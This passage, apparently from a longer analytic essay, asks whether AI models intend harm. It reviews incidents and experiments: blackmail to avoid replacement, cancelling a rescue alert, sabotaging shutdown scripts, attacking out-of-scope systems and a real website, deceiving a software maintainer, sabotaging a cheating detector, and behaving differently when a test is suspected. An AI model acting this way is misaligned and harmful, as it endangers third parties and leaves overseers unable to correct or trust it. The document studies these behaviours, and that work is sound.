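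Mythos 5 dismissed its earlier concern about the risk although nothing had happened to justify its confidence, and we don't usually excuse people who do that. The fact that it hardly ever acknowledged the risk by the time it published the package is therefore a weak defense.

Anthropic also applies the word "recklessness" to Opus 4.7, but its definition doesn't require the model to have noticed the risk. The Code's definition requires that awareness, and Opus 4.7 almost never considered that it might lack permission. Under the Code, it looks negligent about permission, although it knew that the company systems it entered were real. The early version of Opus 4.6 was also mostly negligent, and it tried eight times to end its task, so it is not a good example of a model determined to attack. The research model came closest to an honest mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet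 was real and reached the wrong conclusion, though its bias towards carrying on probably contributed.

Under all of these descriptions, the models broke into the systems deliberately, because they thought the hidden data might be there or could be reached from there. They may not have believed that the systems belonged to anyone real. Mythos 5 had published its package for a different computer, so the installations at the 15 firms were a side effect of its plan.

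In the UK case, the maintainer was a means to carrying out the plan, which depended on his approving the code. If Mythos 5 believed he was a real person, it was deliberately deceiving a real person to harm his project. The strongest evidence that it would do this comes from the three re-runs in which it attacked despite the rule "DO NOT ATTACK", because those attacks can't be explained as a mistake about the rules. In the original run, though, nobody had given it such a rule or told it that the maintainer was real.

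## Controlled experiments on whether models choose harm

Researchers can't rerun a real incident or choose its circumstances, but they can do both in an experiment. They can give a model a reason to cause harm, run the same situation a hundred times and count how often it causes harm, then remove the reason and repeat the test. This is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention. The drawback is that the victims are usually invented, and the model may have detected this.

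### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. The researchers counted how often the model, without being told to blackmail him, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

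Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 blackmailed him in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

The comparison conditions are better evidence of intent than these rates. In one, the replacement would share the model's goal, so only the model's continued use was at stake, and many models still resorted to blackmail. In another, nobody planned to replace the model, but the company's goals now conflicted with the model's, and some models leaked confidential documents. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. The models were therefore using blackmail as a means of protecting their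 position or goal.

In a second scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert was about to call the emergency services. The model could cancel it, but was meant to do so only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. They did more than fail to help, because the rescue would have gone ahead if they had done nothing. For a model trying to avoid replacement, the death was also a means to that end, because cancelling the alert helped only by causing Johnson's death. None of the real accidents and attacks with public evidence comes this close to a machine intending to kill someone. But Johnson was fictional, and Anthropic itself called the scenario extremely contrived.

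Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as cases where models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints this definition as study material, along with Anthropic's statement that the harm came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion. Many of the models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead with it. The comparison conditions, which don't depend on what the models wrote, support calling the harm "intentional" in the sense that the models chose it as a means to an end.

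In May 2026 Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. The company mostly blamed earlier models' behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. But a perfect score on this test does not guarantee restraint elsewhere. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, broke into an outside organisation's machine during a security test.

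### Refusing to be switched off

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. The models worked through simple maths problems, running a command to get each new one. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the model received a message partway through saying that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

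In Palisade's first results, from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. In a later Palisade paper, Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models and found sabotage rates of up to 97 per cent in some versions of the test, even with an instruction not to interfere.

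These models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted because it was unclear which order took priority. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. That is good evidence against a strong wish to survive, at least in those two models. But Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake, which is harder to explain by conflicting orders.

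*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is sceptical of the paper as a whole. It accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also points out that the much larger claim, that future systems will resist when resisting would lead to catastrophe, needs separate support. This seems right, because a model that blocks a script so that it can finish its arithmetic has shown very little about what it would do if lives were at stake.

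Palisade repeated the test in 2026 with a robot dog controlled by a language model. The model's task was to patrol a room, and a camera let it see a person press a button marked as the dog's shutdown switch. It acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. This closely resembles the example of the warehouse agent that turns off an emergency stop, because the model disabled a control on purpose to complete its patrol, and nobody was hurt. Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the behaviour can carry over to a machine that moves around people.

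### Attacks on simulated strangers

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AISI tested the model before its release, using simulated versions of the kind of security exercise that had gone wrong that summer. Each exercise gave the model a target, a list of networks it could attack and, in most cases, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. In one exercise, the summary described more than 19 hours of work. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every command, so GPT-6 Astra never touched a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

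The researchers measured how often a model would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target relies on. The instructions did not suggest such an attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attempted one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI counted every run in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, whether or not the project's maintainer accepted it. Many other runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

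#### What Astra knew about the limits

The original instructions listed the permitted networks but did not explicitly rule out everything else. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and Astra attempted the attack in 4 of 49 runs.

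Most of the attacks therefore depended on a gap in the rules. A person would be unlikely to conclude from a list of two networks that they could attack strangers' software, but the result still suggests that the model did not disregard its instructions entirely. The four attacks that did not depend on the gap are harder to excuse. Souly and colleagues also found that Astra sometimes attacked after writing that its target was out of scope. Its justifications included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that it was the only option left.

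In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. The reply was always the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

Asking permission is better than not asking, and a real supervisor might have refused. But a model that asks whether it may attack someone's project has treated the attack as something that might need approval, which makes ignorance a weaker defence. Similarly, an employee who emails the boss for permission to break into a building, gets an out-of-office reply and breaks in anyway can't claim to have thought nobody would mind.

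#### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, but it also reports a test in which Astra ranked below the other of its two newest models. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target.

| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attempted supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
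| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Both results could be correct, because the tests used different situations. AISI had a language model write its scenarios, with guidance on what tends to provoke this kind of attack. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it had studied closely, and Astra may have learned to behave well in situations like it without learning a more general rule. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in a good result. AISI's finding is easier for outsiders to assess because AISI published its method and five of its starting scenarios. Neither test measures how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

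Models from another company behave similarly. In their replays of the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked the maintainer in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment.

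### An impossible task and a real website

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs studied what AI agents do when they cannot succeed at a task, and some of the agents targeted a real organisation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on. They were told to find the official answers to problems that were supposedly in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, but did not exist. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* adds that the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up or stop.

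On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and private records of how models had performed on FrontierMath. Epoch noticed and opened a "hotline" where the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees or as auditors who needed the data. The agents also sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up, and tried more than 200 times to reach the private records.

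Trajectory Labs found out by reading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy, found the real site and connected to it. When the researchers blocked them, agents found other ways back to it. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing the agents could reach its site. GeekWeek reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its testing on 2 November.

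Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number of agents as 80, a count that may include later runs. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model the agents used. The accounts describe attempts to access the private parts of the real site, but none that succeeded. One agent obtained passwords from a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site.

The agents plainly attempted the intrusions to get the answers. More unusually, they recognized that the copy was a simulation and left it for the real site, probably because only the real site could hold official answers. Mythos 5, by contrast, had excused its attacks by writing that its targets were simulated. Because these agents had just told the two sites apart, it is hard to argue that they attacked the real one by mistake.

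AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that nobody had told the agents to hack websites or impersonate staff, so they chose those methods themselves. The experiment can show that agents behave badly when told never to give up on an impossible task. It can't show that this pressure caused the behavior, because the published figures include no comparison group with a milder instruction or a solvable task. Redwood Research also found impossible tasks behind most of the cheating in the attack on Hugging Face, which offers some support for blaming the task.

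Trajectory Labs has admitted failings, including running experiments without consent. After 20 October, its staff knew that their agents would attack a real website if they could reach one. The staff took precautions before continuing, which counts against recklessness, but the precautions failed within days.

### Models that voice hostile aims

In all of these experiments, harm was a means to another goal. The closest thing to harm as an end in itself comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. None of the examples mentioned humanity or power.

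The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight questions selected to bring out the effect, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

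For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure examples for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no hostility, so the code itself can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples imply. The original examples implied one that would add a flaw to someone's program without telling them.

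Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, including villains. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI proposed that the flawed code had made the model more likely to answer as a nasty character, rather than giving it a new goal. Inside the altered models, they found a pattern of activity that was also strong when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model give worse answers, and weakening it made an altered model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

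Such a model probably doesn't aim at anything. Intention in Bratman's sense involves sticking to a plan, and a model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer and helps politely in the next hasn't committed itself to either. The test also measured only what the model wrote. To find a hostile aim, researchers would have to give the model an opportunity to hurt someone in a way that interfered with its task, and see whether it did so.

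*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, came closer to testing whether models choose harm because it looked at actions. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The security class explanation had a similar effect in the flawed code experiment.

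This gives more weight to OpenAI's discovery that its training had rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face attack. Even so, sabotaging a cheating detector would help a model that cheats, so the sabotage looks more like a way to get away with cheating than an attempt to do harm for its own sake.

### Objections and replies

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes the best-known case against reading too much into such experiments. In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some observers concluded that she had invented a name for it. She might only have been pointing out water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of Nim's signing followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI, argue that researchers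 studying scheming AI likewise rely on anecdotes and talk loosely about minds.

This criticism applies to some of the experiments more than others. A single blackmail email is an anecdote like Washoe's swan, but Anthropic also counted the results when it removed the motives. The security-class condition in Betley and colleagues' experiment is the sort of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The criticism applies most strongly to the Trajectory Labs figures, which have no comparison group. The complaint about language also has some merit, since "intentionally choose" in Anthropic's definition could suggest a richer mental life than any of these experiments tested for.

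#### Stories and leading prompts

Anthropic concedes that its scenario put the affair, the replacement and the deadline close together, which might have led a model to use everything it had read. Because models learn to continue text, a model could have been continuing the scenario as if it were a thriller. Anthropic's later view that stories about evil AI had encouraged the blackmail fits this objection well.

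An agent that is only playing a blackmailer would still send real blackmail if it had a real email account. This common reply to the role-play objection is a good argument that the agent is dangerous, but a weaker one that it intends harm, since an actor who delivers a threat on stage doesn't intend to frighten the other actor. To find out whether a model is merely following the plot, researchers need to change the stakes without changing the plot. Anthropic's comparison conditions did this only partly, because removing the threat to the model also made the story less dramatic.

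The prompts can be leading, too. Palisade gave conflicting orders, and Trajectory Labs pushed its agents very hard. But pushing a model towards a goal is different from telling it to hurt someone, and real users also write demanding and careless instructions. Where researchers tried clearer wording, harmful behaviour usually fell sharply, as it did for Astra. Replays of real incidents mostly showed the same pattern, although Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a plain prohibition.

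#### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it can bias the results in either direction. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed Johnson 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. If the model was acting on those stated beliefs, ordinary tests would make it look safer than it was.

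In the hacking exercises, models tended to treat the idea that they were in a simulation as a reason to attack. How a model responds to a suspected test probably depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model that suspects a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well, whereas one that thinks it is in a practice range may conclude that everything there is a legitimate target. Newer models that refrain from blackmail may therefore have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic found some evidence of the latter in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests.

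Souly and colleagues admit that awareness of the simulation may have contributed to Astra's attacks and might explain part of the increase over earlier models. But they point out that Astra often attacked while unsure whether its target was real, and sometimes after calling the same target real. Astra also invented evidence, declaring in one run that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. That could be an excuse for continuing or an ordinary counting error, since language models often miscount letters.

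Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation isn't real, because some models also write this in real use. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a model is, but whether it knowingly hurt someone still depends on whether it believed the situation was real.

#### Where incidents and experiments differ

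In both experiments and real incidents, the motive mostly appears to be finishing a task. In Anthropic's scenarios, many models also blackmailed someone just to avoid being replaced, but none of the attacks that investigators examined in 2026 appears to have begun with self-preservation. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack even gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. This doesn't refute the blackmail result, because as far as anyone knows, nobody had told those agents they were about to be replaced.
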